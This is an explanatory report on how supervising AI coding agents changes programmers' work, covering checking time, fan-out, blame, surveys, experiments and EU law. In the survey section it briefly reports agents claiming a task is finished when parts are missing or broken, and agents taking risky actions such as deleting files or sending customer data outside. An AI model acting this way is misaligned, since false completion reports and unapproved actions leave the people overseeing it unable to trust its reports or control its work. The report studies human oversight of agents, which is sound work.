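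One Useful Thing offers a way to work out what improvement would do to the job. Suppose a worker gives every task to an agent, checks the result, and does the task by hand if the agent has failed. The average time per task is then:

worker's time = checking time + (failure rate × time to do the task by hand)

In a test by OpenAI covering fields from finance to medicine, experts took about seven hours to do a task and about one hour to check an AI's attempt. GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, matched or beat the experts 72% of the time. The top row below uses those figures, and the other two rows use invented figures. All three leave out the time spent writing instructions.

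| Agent's success rate | Checking | Redoing failures | Total | Share spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 60 min | 118 min | 178 min | 34% |
| 95% | 60 min | 21 min | 81 min | 74% |
| 95% | 10 min | 21 min | 31 min | 32% |

With a more reliable agent, the worker spends less than half as long on each task, but spends three quarters of that time checking because little is left to do by hand. If agents become more reliable but nothing else changes, the job becomes more like the one the critics complain about. For supervision to get lighter, checking also has to get quicker, or people have to be able to skip it safely.

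If the drawbacks are temporary, then as agents improve, the same workers should spend less time checking and approving for each finished piece of work, and their days should get easier. But their days could stay just as hard even if each piece needs less checking and approving, because an employer might use the time saved to assign them more agents, up to the number one person can follow. A programmer may feel relaxed when a week's work takes fifteen minutes, but less relaxed once the boss expects it in seven minutes.

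Even if the prediction is right, it addresses only some of the complaints. With better agents, people would be blamed less often and checking would take less effort, but people would have even less of the hands-on work to do, and better agents alone wouldn't raise anyone's pay.

### Whose experience this is

Much of the enthusiasm comes from people who already had a manager's job or wanted one. The developers who described joy to Simpson had often moved from coding into meetings and running teams, and agents let them build things again. But agents can leave someone who writes code all day with less hands-on work.

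One Useful Thing says its students succeeded partly because they "already knew how to manage". Kilo deliberately hired only engineers who had been managers or senior mentors. Vinay Perneti, a vice-president at Augment Code, which also makes coding agents, told LeadDev that the change can be very liberating "for the right mindset". Other people had chosen to avoid management, and many software companies let them by offering senior engineers a career path that didn't involve managing people. Molochinations' *AI Killed the Individual Contributor* warns that a job many people never wanted may soon be the only one available. Even the sympathetic cate.blog, which thinks anyone can learn these skills, says the people now learning them "didn't sign up for it deliberately".

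The objection means optimists can't assume that everyone else will come to feel as they do, but it doesn't refute their case. Perneti finds that recent graduates do very well with agents too, and most of them have never managed anyone. Many programmers say in surveys that they enjoy working with AI, and some of Anthropic's engineers say they care more about results than about coding.

Changes in who works as a programmer could also hide the problem. After FORTRAN, people who would never have put up with machine code became programmers, and some of those who loved machine code presumably did less of it or left. A 1970 survey of programmers' job satisfaction would have missed anyone who had left. Surveys in the 2030s could likewise show high satisfaction even if many of today's programmers had been miserable and quit.

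## The case that supervising agents is not management

Some people think supervising AI agents is not management, because managing is mostly about looking after people and an agent is a tool. They see a programmer who runs three agents at once as someone using three tools. They therefore reject both the critics' claim that workers take on a manager's duties without the rewards and the optimists' claim that workers get a manager's experience without waiting for a promotion.

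### What managers do for people

In *Management is the wrong analogy for LLM augmentation*, the software engineer Graham Lee borrows a description of good managers from Camille Fournier's book *The Manager's Path*. They care about the people who report to them, teach them, help them through difficult situations, try to advance their careers, and even want them to take over the manager's job one day. Lee points out that a language model has no job or career, so there is nobody for a manager to help in these ways.

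A manager also has power over other people's livelihoods. Someone who loses a job may lose their home, so companies have notice periods, warnings and appeals for dismissals. The payroll programmer can stop an agent halfway through a task and start another a minute later without any such procedure. The programmer can also run three agents in the morning and none in the afternoon, while a manager still has a team when there is no work to hand out.

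Lee thinks it would be just as bad to treat employees like agents. People who use agents often rephrase a request until the output looks right, and they write long files of rules with the important ones in capitals. An employee treated this way could reasonably complain to HR. Lee would rather compare agents to programmers' other tools, such as a text editor or a program that scans code for mistakes.

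Lee also says these tools can't show initiative about problems that nobody mentioned. That is out of date, since agents now often stop to ask about gaps in their instructions. But Lee's main argument still holds, because an agent that shows initiative still has no career to look after.

One developer, who builds software for running teams of agents, guesses that about 30% of a people manager's job carries over to agents, though nobody has measured this. Dividing up work, explaining it clearly and judging the result carry over, but hiring, settling quarrels between colleagues and telling someone they won't get a promotion do not. A programmer who has spent two years supervising agents may therefore be good at briefing and checking but have no practice at giving people bad news.

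Many people answer for results without being managers, such as a salesperson with a target and no team, which counts against the optimists' view that getting results is a manager's real job. People also use "manage" more loosely, as in managing an investment portfolio. Anyone who directs agents is a manager in that sense, but it implies nothing about rank or pay.

### Fairer comparisons

If agents are tools, it is not in itself unfair that people who supervise them don't get a manager's pay. An accountant with a spreadsheet may do the work of several clerks, but few people would say the accountant should therefore earn as much as someone who manages several clerks.

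Even if agents are tools, programmers may have other grounds for a pay rise. A machinist told to watch twice as many machines can fairly ask for more money without claiming to manage them. Likewise, the payroll programmer can complain that the job has become harder for the same salary. Viewing agents as tools also doesn't help programmers who miss writing code.

Lee suggests that hiring an outside agency is a slightly better comparison than managing staff. The client writes down what it wants, agrees when to check progress, and can't assume the agency knows the client's habits. The payroll programmer does much the same with agents. Lee still considers the comparison poor, because an agency's staff learn over time and expect clients to treat them as experts.

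Other jobs resemble parts of the programmer's day. An editor reads someone else's draft, decides whether it is fit to publish and answers for it afterwards, which is quite like reviewing an agent's four hundred lines of tests. But an editor may also spend years helping a writer improve. An inspector can reject a faulty product, but usually has a written standard to check it against and didn't order the product.

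Supervising agents may be most like operating a machine. A machine operator sets up the machine, watches it run, steps in when something goes wrong and answers for the spoiled parts. The main difference is that an agent is more likely than a lathe to produce something that looks perfect but does the wrong thing. Few people would say that a machine operator is missing out by having no staff.

The comparison people choose affects what they ask an employer for. If they see the payroll programmer as a manager, they will ask about title and salary, but if they see the programmer as an inspector, they will ask how much time there is to check each change and whether rejecting one causes trouble with the boss.

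### Answering for delegated work

Critics' complaint about blame does not depend on the word "manager". The payroll programmer approved the overtime fix and has to answer for it, whatever the company calls the role.

Someone who uses a tool may even bear more responsibility than a manager. If an employee is careless, the manager can fairly pass on some of the blame, and the employee may lose a bonus or the job. An agent has no bonus or job to lose, so a programmer who uses one has nobody to share the blame with.

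*Barings, Boeing, and Bots* treats delegating to an AI agent as similar to delegating to a person. Barings was a British bank that collapsed in 1995 after a trader in Singapore hid enormous losses. The courts later barred several of its executives from serving as company directors because they had failed to supervise the trader properly.

Some management researchers think it is useful to compare agents to employees. *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends giving agents defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation, while keeping people responsible for oversight. *To Scale AI Agents Successfully, Think of Them Like Team Members* (Telang, Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) similarly recommends giving each agent a defined identity and limited authority. But a company could do all this without calling the agent an employee, and there is some evidence that calling it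 one does harm.

### Calling an agent an employee

That evidence comes from *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). Emma Wiles, a business professor at Boston University, and three researchers at the consulting firm BCG surveyed 1,261 managers in HR and finance. 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisation chart or on a chart of who does what. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, describes a company with an agent named Kevin, where people ask "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" when something goes wrong.

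The researchers then invited the same managers to take part in an experiment. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. HR managers got job descriptions, and finance managers got budgets. The documents were the same for everyone in each field, but the researchers randomly varied who had supposedly drafted them:

- an AI tool that the manager had recently started using
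- ALEX-3, an "AI employee" that had reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart
- Alex, a human employee who had also reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the chart

Of the 1,261 managers, 857 came back for the experiment, and 813 of those passed an attention check. The analysis covers these 813, except for the accuracy results, which cover only the 713 who submitted reviewed documents.

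Wiles and colleagues measured accuracy with a standard score called F1:

F1 = (2 × P × R) / (P + R)

P is the share of a manager's flags that marked real errors, and R is the share of the planted errors that the manager found. Suppose a document set has twenty planted errors and a manager flags ten passages, seven of which contain real errors. P is then 0.7, R is 0.35 and F1 is about 0.47. This F1 is close to the managers' actual average, so a typical manager missed more than half the errors.

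The managers could also ask for a second reviewer. Almost all did when the request had no consequences, so the researchers repeated the offer with a reward at stake. Managers who asked for help gained tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and lost tickets if they had caught more. Finally, each manager divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organisation's leaders.

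Across all the managers, calling the AI an employee rather than a tool made little difference. It lowered accuracy by less than 1 point out of 100, raised costly requests for a second reviewer by about 2 percentage points, and lowered the managers' own share of responsibility by less than 2 points. None of these changes was statistically significant.

The large effects appeared only among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their charts. These are the estimates for that group:

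| Measure | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1, out of 100) | 44 | 37 | 49 |
| Asked for a second reviewer, with tickets at stake | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% | 57% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% | 0% |

The fall in accuracy from 44 to 37 is about 16%. Heil (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a blog post about a later version of the paper, gives 17% fewer errors found, and BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* gives 18%. The often-repeated 44% rise in escalation is the increase in requests for a second reviewer, from 50% to 72%. These figures describe fewer than a quarter of the managers, though BCG's summary and O’Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, present them as if they applied to managers in general.

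That group was also small. If its members came back at the same rate as everyone else, there were about 190 of them, or roughly 60 for each label. The label's effect on requests for a second reviewer differed between organisations with and without agents on their charts (significant at the 1% level). The evidence for such a difference was less certain for accuracy (5%) and weak for responsibility (10%).

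Researchers who can split a sample in several ways will sometimes find an effect by luck, which they can guard against by announcing the split in advance. The experiment's public registration (Bedard, 2026, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*) doesn't mention organisation charts, and Heil says the split based on them wasn't the main one planned. In the researchers' favour, they also split the managers by daily AI use, industry and company size, and none of these splits gave the same pattern.

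The labels also described the AI tool as new but gave ALEX-3 six months' service. Managers might have checked ALEX-3's work less because they assumed it had a good record, although their accuracy showed no similar drop with documents from human Alex, who had been there just as long. A harder problem is that the organisations that choose to put agents on their charts are larger and keener on AI, so the experiment can't show what would happen if other companies copied them.

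This is reasonable evidence that the label can weaken checking in some workplaces, but not that it usually does. It comes from HR and finance managers in a short exercise. Programmers, who can run tests on an agent's work, may react differently.

### Neither a tool nor a colleague

Wiles told HCAMag, in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, that managers who asked for another reviewer were "just kind of kicking it down the road". That may be true, but most managers had caught fewer than half the errors, so asking for help was usually the right decision. In organisations with agents on their organisation charts, the employee label made managers' decisions about whether to ask match their performance more often, by about 17 percentage points. Some may have realised that they had done a poor job. The experiment didn't include the second review, so nobody knows whether the final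 documents would have been better or worse.

The comparison with human Alex bears most directly on whether supervising agents is management. The participants already managed people or reviewed others' work, and the researchers told them that ALEX-3 was their direct report, so they were the people most likely to treat an agent like a member of staff. Yet participants from organisations with agents on their organisation charts checked ALEX-3's documents less accurately than Alex's and asked for a second reviewer about twice as often.

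They also trusted Alex more with decisions. About 43% of all the managers who had the "AI tool" version would let such an assistant make at least some decisions without a person. The figure was about 23 points higher for a human employee, but calling the AI an employee didn't raise it significantly.

These results support Lee's view that managing people differs from supervising agents. They give less support to the idea that people will naturally treat an agent as a tool. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers put an "AI employee" in a category of its own, at least where their organisation has made the role official.

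Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, writing about the same experiment for business readers, report that calling agents employees didn't meaningfully increase managers' intention to adopt AI.

### Feeling less responsible

One manager told Wiles and colleagues in an interview that nobody would give the AI a poor review or withhold its bonus after a mistake, "but it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". They call this an accountability wedge. People may feel that the AI is responsible, but the organisation can only discipline a person.

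They connect this to a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in 1997 between formal authority, which is the right to make a decision, and real authority, which is effective control over it. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. A manager who approves ALEX-3's budget after a quick look keeps the formal authority but gives up much of the real authority.

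Suppose the payroll company names its overtime agent Otto and lists it as a payroll engineer. After a few weeks, the programmer starts to think of the fixes as Otto's work and reads them a little faster. Then overtime pay comes out wrong, and the programmer's name is on the approval. The programmer had time to read the code properly, so this isn't quite a moral crumple zone. But the company chose a name that made careless checking more likely, and the programmer may be the only one reprimanded.

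People may feel more responsible for a mistake when they work with an AI than when they work with a person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants read about a bank's two-member lending team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but it was unclear which member had caused it. In the first study, participants imagined being on the team. They rated their own responsibility at about 48 out of 100 when their teammate was an AI and 41 when it was a person. The gap ranged from 7 to 14 points across the four studies, and it also appeared when participants judged someone else.

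Nyilasy and colleagues tested several explanations for why participants held the human more responsible. Participants saw the AI as less free to choose its own actions, which helped explain the result. Doubts about whether the AI had a mind did not explain it, and neither did feeling threatened by the AI.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiment on managers. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one, while Wiles and colleagues mainly compared two descriptions of an AI. A job title and a place on the org chart may make an agent seem freer to choose, and so easier to blame. Neither group tested that explanation. The lending studies also used imagined mistakes, and the researchers didn't register their plans in advance.

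Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. Many companies may not have decided who that is. Bramwell (2026), in *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?*, reports on a Wharton study in which managers said it was unclear who should be responsible when AI goes wrong. Naming an owner would clear up the confusion, but it is fair only if that person has enough time, information and power to catch the agent's mistakes.

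## Can people control the work they answer for?

Programmers who supervise agents can usually stop a mistake by refusing a command or sending the code back. It is less clear whether they have enough time or understand what they approve. The best direct evidence is the survey by Wu and colleagues, who asked the same 203 developers how much agents help them, how demanding they find supervision, and what they let through without reviewing it properly.

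### Who answered the survey

Wu and colleagues recruited developers over five weeks in August and September 2026. They posted on social media, mostly LinkedIn, and then used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to reach developers outside North America. They offered $6 for a valid response, received 583 submissions and kept 203.

They had good reason to screen responses strictly. They first removed 122 submissions for problems such as failed attention checks and duplicate answers, including five from respondents that identified themselves as bots or language models. They then removed 251 that had taken less than 13 minutes, because the survey was meant to take 20 to 30. Finally, they read 38 suspicious responses closely and rejected seven, one of which had an answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:". The 13-minute minimum probably excluded some real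 developers who answer quickly. But the main results pointed the same way among people recruited through social media and through Prolific, so neither group alone produced them.

The survey has bigger limits. It covers only people who currently use agents, so it leaves out programmers who tried them, hated them and stopped. Respondents described their own habits, and nobody watched them work. Each person answered only once, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. If people who find supervision demanding are also less satisfied, the supervision may have made them unhappy, or unhappy people may find everything more demanding. Because the respondents were volunteers, the percentages could differ noticeably from those for programmers in general.

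### Less work, but demanding supervision

Most respondents like what agents do for them, and most also find supervising them hard:

| What developers reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Agents reduce their workload | 83% |
| Agents make coding more enjoyable | 72% |
| At least five of ten supervision tasks are very or extremely demanding | 63% |
| They sometimes approve code they don't fully understand | 50% |
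| They worry about answering for code they don't fully understand or that no longer feels like theirs | 46% |

Half of the respondents said both that agents reduce their workload and that at least five supervision tasks are very demanding. If the two answers were unrelated, we would expect about the same share, since 83% of 63% is 52%. So developers who find supervision hard seem about as likely as the others to say that agents save them work.

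Respondents most often found it very demanding to understand code they hadn't written (59%), to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58%), and to work without knowing whether the output was correct and complete (57%). About half find it difficult to spot problems in code that looks plausible, and 41% often see an agent report that it has finished when parts of the work are missing or broken.

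Agents also produce too much code for people to review line by line, according to 69% of respondents. Half sometimes approve code they don't fully understand, and they said they do it because rewriting the code would take too long. One respondent complained that the AI "adds so many lines of code per change" and that the employer put heavy pressure on staff to use it anyway.

Programmers struggled to understand the code they reviewed long before agents existed, and some surely approved a colleague's work without following all of it. Wu and colleagues didn't ask about that, so the 50% has no baseline. But a colleague who wrote the code can normally explain it a month later. If the payroll programmer approves an agent's overtime fix without understanding it, there may be nobody at the company who understands it.

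Lack of time seems to be part of the reason developers approve code they don't understand. They were somewhat more likely to admit doing so if they found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other things or to deal with approval requests and other interruptions, or if they felt pressure to keep up with other people. These correlations are weak, between 0.21 and 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The other eight supervision tasks showed no clear relationship. The cause could also run the other way, since code that someone doesn't understand is harder to supervise.

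### Approving what agents do

Supervising an agent takes more than reading the finished code, because the agent can do damage that doesn't appear there, such as deleting a folder or sending a customer's data to an outside service. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, and 64% of respondents often approved at least one type without looking closely. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools.

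Developers who review code carefully are not much more careful when they approve agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. A large gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might increase both the number of problems they hear about and the number of requests they approve.

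Some of this is reasonable. A programmer who has seen the same harmless command fifty times doesn't need to study it again, and Wu and colleagues treat these answers as a description of habits, not a count of mistakes. Many respondents may also prefer to watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong, as 57% said they do. That explanation is less reassuring for the 65 respondents working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

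Blaming a programmer for approving a one-line command seems fairer than blaming one for the eleven hundred lines of code. The command takes seconds to read, so the programmer had the time and the power to stop it, and usually the information as well. People in Elish's moral crumple zone, by contrast, are blamed for failures they had little control over. The two situations become more alike if agents ask for permission all day, because people give a warning less attention each time they see it. Wu and colleagues suspect that this happens with agents too, but they didn't record how many requests each developer received.

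### Why the work can be more enjoyable and less satisfying

About a quarter of respondents (49 of 198) agreed both that agents had made coding more enjoyable and that agents had reduced their satisfaction with the work. Wu and colleagues explain this using the job demands-resources model, a standard theory in occupational psychology. Their explanation is better than assuming that these respondents agree with any survey statement, though some of them may.

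In this model, job demands are the parts of a job that take sustained effort, such as time pressure or constant interruptions. Job resources help someone do the job well or grow in it, and include support from colleagues, useful feedback and a say in how to do the work. Too many demands mainly lead to strain, while absorption in the work depends mainly on resources, so someone can become more absorbed and more strained at the same time. The payroll programmer may enjoy having an agent finish the tedious reports migration in an afternoon and still go home worn out from following three jobs at once.

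Wu and colleagues used survey data to test whether 22 difficulties (ten supervision tasks and twelve common agent problems) were associated with developers' views of their work. For four statements about reduced satisfaction, self-doubt, worry about jobs and pressure to keep up, 73 of the 88 possible associations were statistically significant. For the statements about things like enjoyment and ownership, only 5 of 88 were. So developers who struggle with supervision report more strain but not much less enjoyment.

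However, the researchers applied the model after seeing the results and didn't design the survey to test it. "Satisfaction" could also arguably be grouped with either strain or enjoyment. If the model is right, an employer would have to relieve the strain by reducing the demands, for example with fewer interruptions, or by adding resources such as time set aside for review. Giving people agents that are more fun to use wouldn't fix the strain.

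### Responsible for code they don't know

In a study of technostress, the strain of using and adapting to technology, by de Souza Santos and colleagues, about 18% of the 121 participants reported losing control of work they still had to answer for. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 46% worried about answering for code they didn't fully understand. The gap is probably because Wu and colleagues offered people a statement to agree with, while de Souza Santos and colleagues asked open questions and counted what people wrote. People tend to volunteer fewer worries than they will agree to, so 18% may be too low and 46% too high.

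Part of the problem is that people may not understand the work well enough to control it. One participant warned that developers who only review could end up "unable to explain why something works the way it does". Another said that checking AI code with subtle errors had taken longer than writing the feature from scratch. Of the 121 participants, 63 described AI making software harder to understand, control or maintain.

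Deadlines make this worse. One participant described demands for high-quality work in very little time, and said developers were still responsible when the rush caused problems. An employer that sets such deadlines takes away some of the programmer's control, whatever the agent does. The study is preliminary, though, and covers AI tools in general, not just agents.

### "AI brain fry"

Control also depends on being alert enough to use it. In March 2026, researchers at BCG and the University of California, Riverside, published findings in Harvard Business Review on what they call "AI brain fry", mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond what a person's mind can handle. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) reports that the study covered 1,488 US workers at large companies.

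Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced brain fry. People using several tools or overseeing several agents were most at risk. ITPro puts the figure at 26% in marketing, 19% in HR, 18% in software development and about 9% among managers and leaders. The rate may be lower among managers because they have less AI output to check, so it doesn't show that experienced managers cope better with supervising AI.

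Checking AI output seems to be the tiring part of working with it. Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, reports that workers whose AI use needed a lot of oversight put in 14% more mental effort, felt 12% more mental fatigue and had 19% more information overload. Rogelberg gives reading and interpreting text written by a language model as an example of high oversight, and an agent doing administrative tasks as an example of low oversight. So using an agent may be less tiring when someone can safely leave it alone than when they have to check every paragraph it writes.

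UNLEASH (2026) reports that people with brain fry had 33% more decision fatigue than those without it, and made 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones. A tired supervisor is therefore more likely to miss a serious mistake and be blamed for it. Those with brain fry were also more likely to intend to leave their employer (34% compared with 25%).

These findings come from a survey, so they have the same problem with cause and effect as Wu and colleagues' survey. People who already want to quit may be quicker to describe their work as exhausting. BCG also advises companies on adopting AI, so it has an interest in problems that better management can solve. Even so, most AI users in the study did not report brain fry, and Rogelberg notes that it was less common where managers provided training and support. The job demands-resources model would predict this, since training and support are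 resources.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers faced a similar problem twenty years ago, when they wanted one person to operate several robots. The number of machines or agents that one person can supervise at the same time is called fan-out. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use as their measure of a robot's autonomy. Interaction time is how long the person then has to spend on it before it can carry on alone. The usual formula is:

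fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of the programmer's attention. While one agent works alone, the programmer has time to deal with four others (20 / 5 = 4), so the programmer can supervise five agents without keeping any of them waiting.

| Agent works alone for | Then needs attention for | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
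| 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 |
| 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 |
| 20 minutes | 15 minutes | 2 |

In the middle row, the agents work alone for twice as long, but the programmer can't supervise any more of them because each one also needs twice as much attention. This could easily happen if agents take on bigger tasks and produce more code for the programmer to read. In the bottom row, the formula gives 2.3, so the programmer can supervise two agents.

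Suppose the payroll programmer's three agents each work alone for 20 minutes and then need 15 minutes of proper checking. The programmer can keep only two of them busy while checking their work properly. Keeping all three busy would mean cutting each check to 10 minutes. If the employer sets targets that only three busy agents can meet, it is in effect telling the programmer to skip a third of the checking, even if it never says so.

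The formula's assumptions overstate how much a supervisor can handle. One is that each agent finishes just as the programmer becomes free, so none has to wait. In practice, agents sometimes finish together, and then either some of them wait or the programmer hurries. Waiting is less dangerous for a coding agent than for a drone in the air, because it only delays the work.

The formula also leaves out the time it takes to switch between agents. If the programmer needs 3 minutes to remember what each agent was doing, then 5 minutes of attention becomes 8, and the fan-out in the top row drops from five to three. When agents work on the same code, their changes can also conflict, and someone has to spend time resolving the conflicts.

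Neglect time is easy to overestimate. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead use activity time, which is how long a robot can keep going before it needs a new command. A robot or a coding agent may be able to keep going for longer than anyone should leave it unwatched. An agent might work for two hours without asking a question after misreading its instructions in the first five minutes. In the Wu survey, the most common reason for stepping in, selected by 65% of respondents, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% selected a risky or destructive command.

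Nobody has established how many agents one person can safely supervise in office work. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind compare the problem to span of control, the number of employees one manager can manage effectively. They argue that it is crucial to find out how many agents an expert can reliably oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors, and they expect the answer to vary with the field and the harm a mistake could do. In Stack Overflow's April survey, most people who used agents worked with just one, so many programmers may still be well below their limit.

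### Would better agents lighten the load?

The same arithmetic helps with the optimists' prediction that supervision will get easier as agents improve. At full fan-out the programmer has no spare time at all, however good the agents are. The load gets lighter only if the programmer stays below that limit. The table shows the share of the day that supervision takes, under the same assumptions as before:

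| Agents | Each works alone for | Each then needs | Share of time spent supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 60% |
| 3 | 40 minutes | 5 minutes | 33% |
| 3 | 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 60% |
| 9 | 40 minutes | 5 minutes | 100% |

The second row shows what optimists hope for. The agents need help half as often, each visit is as short as before, and the programmer gets much of the day back. In the third row, the longer runs produce more to check, so the gain disappears. In the last row, the agents improve as much as in the second, but the employer raises the number of agents to the new limit.

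Some evidence suggests that time saved by AI tends to fill up again. Rogelberg describes an eight-month study of a 200-person US technology company, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who concluded that AI intensified work and blurred the boundary between work and the rest of life. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, which makes employee-monitoring software. The workers' time for focused, uninterrupted work fell by 9% after they adopted AI tools. Both studies concern AI tools in general, and neither followed people as their agents became more reliable. Still, they make the last row look more realistic than the second.

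Even the second row has a problem, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. In the industrial plants she wrote about, automatic systems had taken over the routine work. Operators still had to monitor the systems and handle whatever they couldn't, which was often the hardest part of the job. The more reliable the systems became, the less practice operators got at stepping in, and the worse prepared they were when the systems failed.

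Suppose the payroll programmer reviews ten changes a day. If one change in five has a serious error, the programmer finds one about twice a day and stays alert. If only one in a hundred does, a serious error turns up about once every two weeks. After nine days of finding nothing, the programmer may well be reading faster and expecting the code to be fine. The company is still much better off, because there are a twentieth as many errors to catch. But each remaining error is more likely to get past the programmer, whose name is still on the approval.

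In the Wu survey, developers who gave agents more freedom tended to look less closely at the actions they approved, and they used no more safeguards to make up for it. That could be Bainbridge's irony, or they may have given more freedom to agents that had proved reliable. But in usage records from Anthropic, which Wu and colleagues cite, experienced users of its coding agent let more actions through automatically and also interrupted the agent more often, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention.

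Programmers can catch errors by running automated tests and asking someone else to look, as well as by reading the code themselves. Only 38% of the developers in the Wu survey relied on automated tests to review agents' code, 21% on another developer and 12% on another AI tool. A team that used all of these would depend much less on one person's alertness. Whether people gain more control over the mistakes that better agents still make depends on how their employer organises the checking.

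### Amazon and the senior sign-off

Amazon is an example of how an employer might reorganise checking after failures, although the company disputes much of the account. In early March 2026, its shopping site had four serious failures in one week, one of which locked customers out of the checkout for about six hours. The Financial Times reported that an internal document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a run of incidents, and that someone deleted that reference before the meeting to discuss them.

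News reports also described a new rule at Amazon requiring a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that no such requirement exists. In its own statement, Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements false and says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

Amazon seems to have tightened its checks in some way. Roytburg writes that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, told staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day reset covering 335 critical systems, in which engineers had to get two reviews for each change. Both accounts could be accurate if that rule covers every change, whether or not AI helped to write it. In a separate case, Amazon's cloud business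 denied that an AI agent had caused an outage, but The Stack reports that it afterwards introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use.

Amazon's explanation for the one AI-related incident on its shopping site is that an engineer followed inaccurate advice, which an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It attributes the incident to "user error" that its systems allowed to spread further than it should have. The engineer did choose to follow the advice, but other people had left the wiki out of date, connected the tool to it, and built systems in which one mistake could do so much damage. Amazon accepts the fault in its systems and says it has since updated its internal guidance. Still, "user error" is the kind of label that Elish warns about in her work on moral crumple zones.

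A senior sign-off would help a junior engineer, because a more experienced person would look at the change and share the blame. But it moves the problem of time to the senior engineer. For someone who signs off for six colleagues, each producing three agent-written changes a day, reviewing those 18 changes at 15 minutes each would take four and a half hours. Unless the company frees up that time, the senior engineer will have to skim, and will then answer for code they haven't read properly, and the colleague who submitted it may not have either.

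Wu and colleagues recommend that managers count supervision as part of the work and leave enough time for it. They also want teams to agree on what agents may do without asking. This now depends heavily on the individual developer. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much freedom agents got, while differences between activities such as planning and testing explained about 2%. Two programmers on the same payroll system could therefore run very different risks without either they or their manager choosing this.

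### What European law requires

A rule in the European Union's AI Act comes close to matching responsibility with control. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers, the organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems, to assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. The duty falls on the employer, so it can't just name an overseer and leave that person to cope.

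Some of the people in these surveys would fall short of that standard through no fault of their own. In the technostress study, 62 of the 121 participants had received formal training from their employer in using AI responsibly, and 55 had received none. Most programmers have the authority to reject an agent's work. Support is the vaguest of the requirements. It could reasonably include enough time to check, but Article 26 doesn't mention the overseer's time, workload or pay, and it leaves employers free to organise their own resources.

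The rule doesn't apply yet. The EU had planned to start enforcing it in August 2026, but postponed it with an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The amendment didn't change the wording on competence, training, authority and support, as the updated text in EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

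Even then, the rule probably won't cover most agent supervision, because whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. At work, the category covers AI that helps decide who gets hired, promoted or dismissed, or that assigns tasks based on people's behaviour. Examples in the European Commission's *Employment* include software that ranks job applicants and a system that assigns cases to a law firm's junior lawyers based on their billing hours and how quickly they answer emails. Ordinary coding agents don't fit that description, so the payroll company would have no Article 26 duties to its programmer for supervising the agent that fixes overtime pay. If the company used an agent to rank applicants for the programmer's job, it would have to give the person overseeing that agent training, authority and support.

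## Do pay and status follow the responsibility?

Critics of agent supervision say that workers take on a manager's responsibility without a manager's pay. How much they lose depends on why employers pay managers more, because some of the extra pay may have little to do with responsibility. The evidence comes from people who supervise other people, from earlier kinds of automation, and from experiments on how people judge AI users. None of it measures what employers pay for agent supervision.

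### What people earn for managing others

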